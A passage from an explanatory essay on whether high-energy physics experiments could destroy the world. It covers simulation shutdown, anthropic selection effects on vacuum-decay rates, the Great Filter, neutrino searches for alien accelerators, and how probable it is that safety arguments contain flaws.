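| The observable universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 | 9 × 10^101 joules, about 3 × 10^30 times what the universe contains |
| The Earth in full detail | 10^75 | 2.6 × 10^52 joules, the mass of 140,000 Suns |
| The Earth down to 10^−23 metres | 1.7 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^28 joules, two minutes of the Sun's output |

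The coarse Earth in the last row is just detailed enough to account for the most energetic neutrinos that physicists have detected. Storing its data would be feasible, but the program would have to advance in steps of 4 × 10^−32 seconds to follow these neutrinos. Even a black hole used as a computer would take between one million and a hundred million years to simulate one second.

Bostrom objects that a simulation only has to look real to its inhabitants. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper, and their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* argues that the paper does not address Bostrom's basic premise. The computing estimates support their argument. Vazza's full-detail Earth uses about 10^25 bits for each atom. Simulating eight billion minds would take at most about 10^30 operations per second, fewer by a factor of more than 10^50 than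 running the coarse Earth in real time.

In the journal version of the paper, Vazza counters that people who share a world and do physics experiments in it need a consistent model of that world, down to very small scales. But a program could generate a plausible detector reading without calculating every event inside the Earth. Vazza concedes that the simulation could run in a universe with very different physical constants.

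*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) argues that our universe can't be a simulation. It treats a complete theory of physics as a finite list of axioms from which a computer derives results. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The paper takes some of these to be physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. It concludes that no algorithm could generate all of physics, as a simulation would have to.

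The essay *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* objects that limits on what a program can decide do not restrict what it can execute. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. No general method can predict whether any given pattern will eventually die out, but a laptop can still run the pattern step by step. Faizal and colleagues also rely on John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human understanding goes beyond any algorithm, but most logicians reject that argument. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, considers Faizal and colleagues' paper important, but has written earlier papers on the same theme with two of them. Neither energy nor logic rules out a simulation that leaves out some detail.

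### Would discovery lead to shutdown?

Greene argues that a successful test could be fatal:

1. There is a serious chance that we live in an ancestor simulation.
2. Its purpose may well be historical research. To find out what caused the First World War, for instance, researchers would run many histories with slightly different beginnings and compare them.
3. If an experiment showed the inhabitants that they lived in a simulation, and this changed their history, the run would no longer be a reliable guide to an unsimulated world.
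4. Programmers usually stop a run that has gone wrong, because that is simpler and safer than repairing it.
5. The end of our world would be far worse than the knowledge is good, so the experiment is irrational unless the chance of that outcome is exceedingly small.

We learn little from a test that finds no sign of a simulation, because a better simulation would give the same result. Greene compares running such a test to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. Merely thinking about the simulation argument is safe, since people in an unsimulated world would do that too.

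The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham reply that discovering we live in a simulation would probably change little. People would still face wars and climate change, and many already believe that someone created the world. People in an unsimulated world could also make this "discovery" by mistake, through bad science, so researchers there could still learn from how people reacted. The simulators might live in a simulation themselves, which would give them a reason to study what happens when a society finds out. They might then stop the runs that seemed unlikely to get that far. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham conclude that a strong precautionary principle gives no advice here, because it would recommend both doing the experiment and not doing it.

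That goes a little too far, since opposite risks need not be equally likely, but nobody has evidence about which is larger. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) similarly argues that simulators have probably wondered whether they are simulated themselves, so they would expect their simulated civilizations to wonder too.

Greene's case is weakest on how the simulators would respond to a discovery. They would have to notice it before they could end the simulation because of it, and Bostrom points out that they could then return to a saved copy or edit people's memories. Greene objects that large changes spoil a simulation for research. But removing the flaw that revealed the simulation would make its history more like that of an unsimulated world. Bostrom still thinks it would be wiser not to run a decisive test, though such a test would be hard to design because simulators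 could easily fake the results.

An experiment might also crash the simulation by accident. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* suggests that simulations that use little computing power may have weaker protection against bugs. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham see no reason why a test for simulation should be more likely to hit a bug than anything else people do. Their argument is less convincing for extreme physics in general, because programs often fail under conditions that their makers never tried.

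### Running simulations and building superintelligence

Greene sees a similar danger in running simulations of our own. In Greene's main example, a computer scientist called Margaret has written a program that simulates millions of versions of her past. It ends any version in which the simulated Margaret runs the program herself. Her copies have the same reasons as she does, so if she decides to run it, they probably will too, and she is almost certainly one of them. Greene assigns running the program a value of 1 for the original Margaret and −1 for a copy, and not running it a value of 0. If p is the probability that she is the original, given that she runs it, the expected value of running it is

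p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

With a million copies, this is very close to −1, so she should leave the program alone. This calculation treats her choice as evidence about whether she is the original or a copy. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, may give no stable answer. As Margaret becomes more confident that she will refrain, she can also be more confident that she is the original and that running the program would be safe. Greene infers that a careful civilization would not run ancestor simulations, and that we therefore have a reason to doubt that we live in one.

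Every computer in a simulated world adds to the load on the computer outside, so the argument might seem to rule out any large computer, including one that runs a superintelligence. Greene replies that ordinary programs need limited computation, while simulations within simulations could multiply without end. But a simulated computer can perform only as many operations per second as its hardware allows, so running a million ancestor simulations puts no more load on the outside computer than searching for prime numbers for the same length of time. If the load leads to shutdown, the danger comes from building and using the machine, whatever program it runs. Bostrom suggests that simulators might limit a civilization's computing power, or end the simulation soon after the civilization used too much, though they might spare the individuals inside.

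If the world is simulated, humanity's computers probably still add little to the simulators' workload. A superintelligence that used the Sun's whole output could add far more. Under the kT ln 2 limit on the energy needed to erase a bit, it could erase about 10^47 bits per second at room temperature. If each erased bit counts as one operation, that is about 10^17 times the highest estimate for all human minds combined. The simulators might fake a distant galaxy, but they could not easily fake this computation. For example, anyone can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, so the simulation would have to find the real factors or tamper with everyone who checks.

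A superintelligence could also probe finer scales. The grid test depends on the energy of a single particle, not the collision energy, so one accelerator would be enough. With the plasma technology Loeb envisages, a machine 100,000 km long could accelerate protons to 10^11 GeV. Experimenters could aim the protons in any direction instead of waiting for cosmic rays.

A superintelligence about to start a large number of ancestor simulations would have a stronger reason than we have to think that it lived in a simulation. It would know that at least one civilization had survived long enough to run them and wanted to, which would count heavily against the first two of Bostrom's alternatives. It could give up ancestor simulations and tests for a grid, but it could hardly give up large-scale computing. If simulators do stop worlds that take too much computing power to run, its everyday work would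 be more likely than a collider to trigger a shutdown.

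## Does our survival so far show that such disasters are rare?

Our part of the universe has lasted 13.8 billion years, and the cosmic-ray argument uses this as evidence that natural collisions are harmless. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, object that nobody could have observed anything else, because only places that have survived contain observers. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Suppose vacuum decay destroyed the average region of space every 10,000 years. A few planets would survive for billions of years by luck, and anyone able to think about the question would live on one of them. They would look back on a long, quiet history, as we do, but could expect to last only another 10,000 years or so.

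Tegmark and Bostrom raised this point five years after RHIC began running. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider it a real flaw in the collider's safety case.

### Places we could have lost

One remedy is to look at places whose destruction would not have killed us. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that no other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. Suppose such a disaster strikes any given planet once every τ billion years on average. The chance that all seven of our neighbours would survive for 4.6 billion years is then

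e^(−7 × 4.6/τ)

which is below 5% unless τ is at least 11 billion years.

The survival of nearby planets is evidence that such disasters are rare only if the Earth would have survived the loss of one, and for strangelets it might not have. Dar and colleagues estimate that a star like the Sun would release 10^46 joules as it turned into strange matter. Scaled to the mass of Venus, that is about 2 × 10^40 joules. At Venus's closest approach, the Earth would intercept as much energy as it receives from the Sun in more than 20 million years. Unless most of the energy escaped as neutrinos, life here would end, so the survival of nearby planets may be subject to the same selection effect as our own.

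Distant stars are better evidence than our own survival, because we would be here whether or not a white dwarf hundreds of light years away had survived. The great age of such stars therefore counts fully against dangerous black holes, and the lack of unexplained supernovae counts fully against strangelets.

Vacuum decay leaves no evidence of this kind, because nobody could see a destroyed region and live.

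### The Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom found an indirect test. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would rarely have formed. Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

They started with a model by Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson of how many habitable planets formed at each time in the history of the universe. It allows for the slow build-up of the heavy elements that planets need, and for exploding stars that might sterilize them. Now let τ be the average time before vacuum decay reaches a given place. A planet that forms at time t_p and takes a further time t_o to produce observers must escape for the sum of the two, and the probability of that is

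e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ)

Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve. But if they take equally long on average on early and late planets, the second factor is the same for both and cancels out. That leaves the planet-formation curve multiplied by e^(−t_p/τ), which Tegmark and Bostrom rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

If τ were one billion years, this factor would make a planet that formed as late as ours 60 times less likely to have observers than one that formed five billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated what share of all observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth or later. The share is 5% for a τ of 2.5 billion years, 1% for 1.6 billion and 0.1% for 1.1 billion, so these are the lower limits on τ at 95%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. Errors in the planet-formation model could shift the limits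 by perhaps 20%.

To get from there to accelerators, they rounded the last limit to one disaster per billion years. They also took from the Brookhaven review that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. The yearly risk from accelerators is then at most

10^−9 / 10^3 = 10^−12

which they called "reassuringly small".

### Kent's objections

Tegmark and Bostrom's argument, published in *Nature* on 8 December 2005, applied the limit to any natural catastrophe that would permanently sterilize a planet, not just vacuum decay. Eight days later, Kent (2005) replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this was a fundamental error, because frequent catastrophes would not generally mean that most civilizations arose early.

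Hazards that strike planets one at a time, such as asteroids, can hit a planet only after it forms, so the planet has to escape them only for the time t_o. The factor e^(−t_p/τ) then disappears, early and late planets are equally likely to survive, and we can learn nothing about τ from the Earth's formation date. The factor is justified only if a disaster before the Earth formed would have prevented it from forming, as vacuum decay would have.

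Kent withdrew the comment after two days, but Tegmark and Bostrom accepted the point. In their revised version of 21 December, they thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They use the formation date only for vacuum decay and rely on the survival of planets and old stars for the other hazards.

Kent also objected that the Brookhaven review did not establish the factor of 1,000. If the factor were only 10, the limit would be 10^−10 per year. Even 10^−12 is not obviously reassuring, since it is 1,000 times the 10^−15 limit that Kent had derived from British radiation rules. The revised paper still gives 10^−12. Kent's doubt about the factor is serious for strangelets, because physicists cannot be sure which natural collisions are equivalent to a collider's. It hardly matters for vacuum decay at RHIC's energies, because natural collisions in our past light cone outnumber RHIC's planned total by more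 than 10^35 to one.

### A danger that grows with time

The formula e^(−t/τ) treats the danger as constant. For vacuum decay it should increase, because bubbles from farther away have time to arrive. The number of bubbles that could have reached a place by time t is proportional to the volume of its past light cone in space and time. If one ignores the expansion of the universe, that volume grows as t^4, so the probability of surviving until t is

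e^(−(t/τ)^4)

Tegmark and Bostrom note that this makes their limit stronger, because it counts more heavily against late planets. If τ is five billion years, then under the original formula a planet formed when the Earth did is 44% as likely to have observers as one formed five billion years after the Big Bang. Under the new formula, it is about 1/20,000 as likely. The time observers take to evolve no longer cancels out, but including it would make late planets even rarer.

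Our survival limits the average rate of vacuum decay in the past, but today's rate could be higher than that average. If the expected number of decays so far grows as t^4, the current rate is four times the past average. In *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time*, Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues (2015) calculated a factor of 3.7 for an expanding universe. As dark energy comes to dominate the expansion, the rate will level off at about 56 times the past average. So if the average rate until now was at most one decay per 13.8 billion years, today's rate could be one per 3.7 billion years, and the eventual rate one per 250 million. Kashyap and colleagues add that allowing for extreme luck weakens these limits about tenfold, to one decay per 370 million years today and one per 25 million eventually.

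That still puts the chance of natural vacuum decay in the next century below one in three million. This limit would be much less comforting to a civilization that planned to last for billions of years. The Standard Model predicts a far longer lifetime for the vacuum, but unknown particles could shorten it. If they do, survival so far is the only evidence that limits how likely decay is.

### The anthropic shadow

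Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to disasters that life might survive. Suppose that in a given million years a supervolcano has a probability P of erupting, and that our ancestors would have had a probability Q of surviving it. Among the histories that lead to us, the share that contain an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or one in 11. The true probability of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times what the survivors' record suggests. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and for vacuum decay Q is zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that a record without vacuum decay is worthless as evidence, and that Hut and Rees's cosmic-ray argument should not reassure us. They accept Tegmark and Bostrom's limit because it uses the dates when planets formed.

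Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the figure of 5.5 answers the wrong question. Someone who already knew P could predict that survivors would have seen few eruptions. We have to reason in the other direction, from the record to P, and our survival is part of the record. Suppose there have been n periods with k eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of that history is

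C(n,k) P^k (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to distribute k eruptions over n periods. The factor Q^k does not contain P, so it has no effect on which value of P fits best. That value is k/n, the observed frequency, just as it would be if eruptions were harmless.

The shadow disappears because two effects cancel. If Q = 0.1, the chance that life survives 20 periods is about six in a million (0.55^20) when P = 0.5, but 18% when P is one in 11. A long history of survival is therefore strong evidence for a low P, and this offsets the eruptions that survivors are bound to miss.

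Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens extinction. Jill could have looked at the Earth and found it dead, while Jack could not. But they know the same facts about the Earth's history, and Thomas sees no reason why being Jack instead of Jill should change what those facts imply about P. Nobody could be in Jill's position with vacuum decay, because the bubble would destroy Mars too. Thomas thinks this makes no difference, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had different evidence.

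By this reasoning, Tegmark and Bostrom left out most of their evidence on vacuum decay. They took the existence of observers for granted and used only the Earth's late formation as evidence. Thomas counts the universe's whole 13.7 billion years (the 2005 estimate of its age) as survival, with probability e^(−13.7/τ), and gets a τ above 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, compared with their 2.5 billion. At 99.9% confidence, the same formula gives 2.0 billion years instead of 1.1 billion. The two sides therefore differ by less than a factor of two on the one hazard where selection effects cannot be avoided. Thomas's figure does not need a planet-formation model, which Ord and colleagues saw as a weak point of Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate.

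### How to reason from one's own existence

Thomas acknowledges that the reply depends on a disputed choice about how people should reason when they do not know who or where they are. Suppose the universe contains an immense number of inhabited regions, and two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. Under the safe hypothesis every region survives, and under the deadly one only one in a million does.

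According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Both hypotheses imply that every observer finds a surviving region around them, so your survival favours neither, and the anthropic shadow is real. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The safe hypothesis implies a million times as many observers, so it becomes a million times as likely as the deadly one. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that the effect vanishes under self-indication and otherwise depends on a special choice of who counts as a possible observer. If the universe contained only one inhabited region, survival would be evidence of safety under either assumption, because the deadly hypothesis would probably leave nobody at all.

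Philosophers have not agreed on a rule. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists a proof that self-indication exactly cancels the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. That appeals to people who find the doomsday argument absurd, but self-indication also favours enormous populations merely because they are enormous. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that statisticians ordinarily accept that unlucky data will sometimes mislead. In these problems, however, somebody really has the misleading data. In a large enough universe where such disasters are common, a few lucky civilizations would survive for a long time and wrongly conclude from their history that they were safe.

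Plaga (2007), in *Empirical constraints on vacuum decay in the stringy landscape*, takes the anthropic shadow to its extreme. If space is infinite, it contains infinitely many regions with the same history as ours, and infinitely many of them survive however fast the vacuum decays. Plaga concludes that our survival sets no limit on the vacuum's lifetime, which could be a tiny fraction of a second. Plaga proposes an experiment in which a quantum measurement decides whether to blow apart a one-tonne sphere. The explosion would slightly reduce the volume of space and time in which bubbles can form, so if the vacuum's lifetime were shorter than 6 × 10^−13 seconds, survivors would see the sphere explode more often than expected.

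But the analysis of this experiment compares shares of the surviving histories, and Tegmark and Bostrom's argument works again by that measure. If the lifetime were that short, survivors would become vastly rarer every second, so practically all observers would live at the earliest moment when observers could exist. But we live later than that moment.

Selection effects can also make vacuum decay seem more likely. Page (2006), in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, considers that random fluctuations in empty space might very occasionally produce a brief, isolated observer. If the vacuum lasted long enough while space kept expanding, such observers would vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Most of their experiences would be chaotic, unlike ours, so Page infers that the universe probably decays before they become the majority. *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe*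 (2009) adds that the decay cannot be too fast either, because planets and their inhabitants need time to form. The fastest acceptable rate would then be about 1,000 times the slowest. This conclusion contradicts the Standard Model's prediction by some 200 powers of ten, and it depends on counting fluctuations as observers like us. It therefore gives more reason to doubt this way of counting than to expect decay within 20 billion years.

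### Natural rates and artificial experiments

Tegmark and Bostrom's argument does not cover disasters that become possible only with new technology. They can apply natural rates to accelerators only as long as the same collisions happen far more often in nature than in the accelerator.

For a collider at 10^10 GeV, that condition can fail. The 95% limit allows the expected number of natural decays in our past to be as high as about 5.5 (13.7 divided by 2.5). If all the danger came from the estimated ten billion natural collisions in open space at that energy, each could carry a risk of up to 5.5 × 10^−10. A collider that used the Sun's whole output could match nature's total in about two days. The expected number of decays in its first year could then be about 1,000, so the limit gives no assurance. Thomas's method lowers that number only to about 550. The possible risk per collision would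 be lower if far more collisions occurred inside the sources of cosmic rays, but nobody has shown that they do.

Our survival is no evidence that experiments without a natural counterpart, such as Strumia's crossed electron beams, are safe. This would be true even if there were no observation selection effects.

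## Could such accidents explain why we see no other civilizations?

If advanced civilizations tended to destroy themselves with physics experiments, that might explain why we see no others. In 1950 Enrico Fermi asked fellow physicists where everybody was, and the question became known as the Fermi paradox. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, many with planets much older than ours. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, estimates that self-replicating probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the galaxy within a couple of million years. Yet astronomers have found no sign that any civilization has done so.

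### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, turned this puzzle into an argument about our own future. Dead matter must pass through many steps to become a civilization that visibly rebuilds galaxies. These include a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, and the move from our present stage to large-scale colonization. None of the roughly 10^21 stars in our past light cone seems to have produced such a civilization, so at least one step must be extremely improbable.

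Hanson calls this combined improbability the Great Filter. We may have already passed most of it, which would make us very lucky. But if most of it lies ahead, nearly every civilization at our stage fails, and we probably will too. Hanson writes that in that case we should be especially wary of "world-destroying physics experiments".

Centauri Dreams' *The Rest is Silence* (2025) points out that our observations fit an empty universe and one full of undiscovered civilizations equally well. But Bostrom compares colonization to a fire that needs only one match, so a full universe would look empty only if every civilization stayed small and quiet, or failed.

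### Accidents that destroy one planet

A strangelet or a stable black hole could destroy civilizations one at a time, but each accident would leave remnants. A planet turned into strange matter would still pull on its star, and its moons and spacecraft would survive. A civilization with self-sufficient settlements on other worlds could keep spreading. To explain why we see no others, the accident would have to happen before a civilization had such settlements.

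The accident would also have to happen to practically every civilization. If n civilizations reach our stage and a fraction s of them escape, about n × s spread. For the galaxy to be silent, that number can be no more than about one. Lacki notes that reasonable guesses allow for millions of civilizations in our galaxy's history. With one million, the accident would have to happen to all but about one. Even a danger that only one civilization in a million escaped would account for just six of the 21 powers of ten in Hanson's count of stars.

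Bostrom concludes that the most likely filter of this kind is a technology that virtually every civilization discovers and hardly any survives. Ordinary colliders don't fit this description well. Humanity has run RHIC and the LHC without harm, and much of what a 100 TeV collider could do has already happened in cosmic-ray collisions. Reaching much higher energies would take a ring thousands of kilometres around, and a civilization able to build one might well have settled other worlds first. A small experiment that assembled cold strange matter would be a better candidate, because a civilization could try it before settling other worlds. But nearly all civilizations would have to try it, and nobody has shown that it would be dangerous.

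Hanson also imagines that new universes might be easy to create and offer unlimited resources. Every civilization might then make them, and each attempt might set off an explosion as powerful as a supernova, killing any colonists nearby. The known models do not predict such an explosion. The 10-kilogram black hole that a laboratory universe might leave behind would release about 10^26 times less energy than a supernova.

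### Bubbles that leave no one to notice

Vacuum decay cannot explain why we see no other civilizations, because the bubble would reach us almost as soon as the light from its formation. If a civilization has already triggered decay, we still see it as it was before. Hanson's estimate of the Great Filter excludes vacuum decay by assuming that the universe has survived in its familiar state.

Decay can explain the silence only through an observation selection effect, in that observers exist only where nobody near enough has triggered it yet. Suppose that N earlier civilizations arose in our past light cone, and that each had a chance q of triggering decay early enough for the bubble to have reached us. For small q, the chance that our location survived is

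(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−Nq)

| Earlier civilizations (N) | Chance of survival if q = 1% | Value of q at which survival falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 10^−4343 | 0.0003% |

By Thomas's reasoning, our survival is evidence that Nq is below about 3, but if the anthropic shadow is real, our survival is not evidence about q at all.

Even on Thomas's view, we learn only about the product of N and q. If we knew that 1,000 older civilizations had built giant accelerators, we could conclude that q was probably below 0.3%. But we see no other civilizations, so N may be zero, and then q could be anything up to 100%.

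Selection also empties the sky less than one might expect. Suppose civilizations arise independently, and an average of M would be in view if nobody ever triggered decay. The chance of exactly N is e^(−M) M^N / N!, and the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − q)^N. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the same kind of distribution with a lower average:

M_seen = M(1 − q)

If M is 1,000 and q is 50%, only one place in 10^217 survives, but its inhabitants would typically see 500 other civilizations. For them to see one or none, q would have to be at least 99.9%. Nearly every civilization would then have to trigger a bubble, which is almost as strict a requirement as the one for local accidents.

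The requirement is weaker if civilizations become more common over time. Survival becomes unlikely once N is much larger than 1/q, so most observers live before N gets that large. If q is 1%, they might still see dozens of civilizations, but if q is 30% or more, many would see none. A q that high is more plausible if civilizations spread first, because each new settlement adds possible experimenters.

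This version could explain the silence, but it implies that we are an early civilization. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's rather late formation to put an upper limit on the rate of natural vacuum decay. That evidence is weaker here, because artificial decay could begin only after the first civilizations had matured. The explanation also fails if the disaster comes after a long delay. If a civilization visibly rebuilt its galaxy for a million years before triggering decay, observers at any distance would have about a million years to see it.

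### Looking for giant accelerators

Lacki suggests that curiosity could lead at least a few civilizations to build Planck-energy accelerators, even if they didn't want to colonize anything. These machines would produce particles with energies of 10^15 GeV or more, at least several thousand times those of the most energetic known cosmic rays. Radiation and magnetic fields in space would stop most of these particles or drain their energy, but fewer than one neutrino in a thousand would interact on its way to us.

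The builders could hardly contain the neutrinos, because stopping one takes about eight kilometres of water, and a thick enough shell around an accelerator the size of the solar system would have at least 10,000 times the mass of the Sun. Lacki adds that some builders might release neutrinos deliberately, to advertise their machine and discourage others from building more.

A neutrino with this much energy produces a radio pulse when it strikes ice or the Moon's surface, so radio telescopes can use the whole near side of the Moon as a detector. To turn the lack of detections into a limit on accelerators, Lacki adds up the neutrinos from every source in the universe:

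energy flux ≈ c n L t / (4π)

Here n is the number of sources per unit volume, L is the power each emits in neutrinos, and t is the time they have been running, about ten billion years. The typical distance between sources is n^(−1/3). For sources with a galaxy's power, ten billion times the Sun's, Lacki found a spacing of more than 100 megaparsecs at neutrino energies up to 3 × 10^15 GeV. A megaparsec is 3.26 million light years, and a cube 100 megaparsecs on a side contains about 5,000 large galaxies. At higher energies, the spacing was at least 30 megaparsecs, a limit based on the gamma rays that the few interacting neutrinos would produce.

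*Combined constraints on the diffuse flux of cosmic neutrinos* (Troitsky 2026) brings together the published searches up to 10^17 GeV, about a hundredth of the Planck energy. In Lacki's formula, the new limits give a spacing of roughly 120 megaparsecs at 10^15 GeV and 50 at 10^16 GeV. They improve little on earlier limits because the data at these energies are old. Above 10^16 GeV, all the data come from the FORTE satellite, which observed Greenland's ice for an effective three days between 1997 and 1999.

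Newer detectors have improved the limits at lower energies. *The First Array-Wide Diffuse Flux Search for UHE Neutrinos* (Salcedo-Gomez and Muzio, 2026) reports that an array of radio antennas in the ice at the South Pole found no neutrinos in 10.6 years. This gives the tightest limit above about 4 × 10^10 GeV, in a range that ends far below the Planck energy.

These spacings apply only to steady sources that emit in all directions. Lacki concedes that every galaxy could have contained a Planck-energy proton collider that ran in short bursts. The searches place even weaker limits on colliders at the Higgs field's instability scale, which need far less power. If each such collider used the Sun's whole output and turned all of it into neutrinos of a few billion GeV, Troitsky's limits would still allow roughly 50,000 colliders for every large galaxy.

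### A treaty between civilizations

In Scientific American, Avi Loeb proposes a "Planck Collider Treaty", modelled on the 1963 agreement that restricted nuclear tests, to address the danger from other civilizations' colliders. Loeb worries that electrons colliding at the Planck energy might trigger vacuum decay, a possibility that the record of natural collisions does not rule out.

Loeb estimates that if all the dark energy behind the bubble's wall turned into heat, it would warm space to 30 degrees above absolute zero. That would barely affect a planet whose surface is ten times hotter. But in Coleman's thin-wall calculation, the wall carries all the energy. After travelling 10,000 light years, each square metre of the wall would hold about 20 billion joules, as much as several months of direct sunlight would deliver to the same area. Loeb does not discuss what would happen to particles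 inside the bubble, and those effects could be worse.

Loeb argues that in the distant future only our galaxy and its nearest neighbours will need to sign, because the expansion of space will have carried all other galaxies out of reach. But a bubble that formed today in a galaxy several billion light years away could still reach us eventually.

The treaty would also be very hard to negotiate or enforce. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, so a single exchange of messages would take five million years. A breach that triggered decay would leave nobody to respond. The proposal makes more sense as a rule that each civilization adopts on its own.

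### What the silence predicts for us

Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. If eleven steps each had a 1% chance, the chance of passing all of them would be 10^−22, low enough to explain why none of 10^21 stars has produced a visible expansion.

The fossil record does not rule this out, even though life on Earth passed each biological step in a few billion years or less. Hanson compares the steps to locks that a burglar must pick within an hour. Suppose three of the locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases when the burglar opens every lock in time, those three take about 12, 14 and 14 minutes. So we can infer little about how improbable a step was from the time it took on Earth.

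Other civilizations might instead exist but have started expanding too recently for us to notice. If one started a billion light years away and expanded at 99% of the speed of light, we would see it only about ten million years before it arrived. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (2020) argues that a colonization wave could reach us soon if there is no universal filter. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Berezin, 2018) proposes that the first civilization to spread wipes out all others, and that we may be the first.

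*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* also gives a reason to take a later filter seriously. Universes where life spreads between stars contain more observers, so we probably live in one if the disputed self-indication assumption is right. In that case, the origin of life would not be the filter.

Rare life seems a better explanation than physics disasters for why we see no other civilizations, because it requires no unknown hazard. For vacuum decay to be the explanation, it would have to be possible, within reach of technology, and a common result of what civilizations do. The absence of visible civilizations is therefore only slight evidence that such disasters happen.

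The explanations still imply different futures. If local accidents are the filter, we should expect one before we settle other worlds. If bubbles explain the silence, our chance of triggering one is probably high, and one triggered by another civilization may already be heading toward us. If life is rare, the silence is not evidence about whether a giant accelerator is safe, because perhaps nobody has built one before.

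Bostrom hopes to find no life on Mars, because life that evolved there independently would suggest that the early steps are easy and the filter lies ahead. For the same reason, signs of an alien civilization would usually be bad news. An alien Planck-energy accelerator that had run for years would be a partial exception, because it would show that a great many collisions at that energy had not started vacuum decay.

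## Can a superintelligence be sure enough that an experiment is safe?

Some experiments that a superintelligent civilization could attempt have no natural counterpart, so the case for their safety would have to rest on theory and calculation, either of which could contain a mistake. Even when an expert calls a disaster impossible, as Bethe did with igniting the atmosphere, the expert may have overlooked something.

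Ord and colleagues express this in a formula. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the safety argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The figure in a safety report is only P(X|A), because no argument can fully allow for its own mistakes.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with perhaps one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw. Even with a flaw, catastrophe seems unlikely, so give it one chance in a thousand in that case too. Then

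P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

The total probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if the report had concluded that catastrophe was impossible, making P(X|A) zero, the total would still be about one in a million. Bethe's "impossible" and the 1946 analysis's "distant probability" are therefore compatible.

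Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil is harmless, but Ord and colleagues argue that the formula still permits it. They reason that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take risk reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million.

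### How often good arguments fail

Retraction rates give a rough estimate of P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that biomedical journals had retracted about six papers in every 100,000. The study estimated that if all journals had received as much scrutiny as the best ones, the rate would have been between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true error rate is probably higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

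A sound argument needs an adequate theory (T), an adequate model of the particular case (M) and correct calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Physicists have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess. A model can fail even when the theory behind it is sound. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Theories can fail too. Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity, which heats the interior, and the Earth is more than 100 times older than he calculated.

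Dar and colleagues' argument that strangelets would have caused extra supernovae has about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw. That is more than a million times its bound on the yearly risk from RHIC. The bound is credible only if the chance of disaster would still be below about one in a million if the argument were flawed.

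For the LHC, Ord and colleagues imagine a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety report is unsound, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would have to be below 1.5 × 10^−7. Even if the report had only a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound report would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

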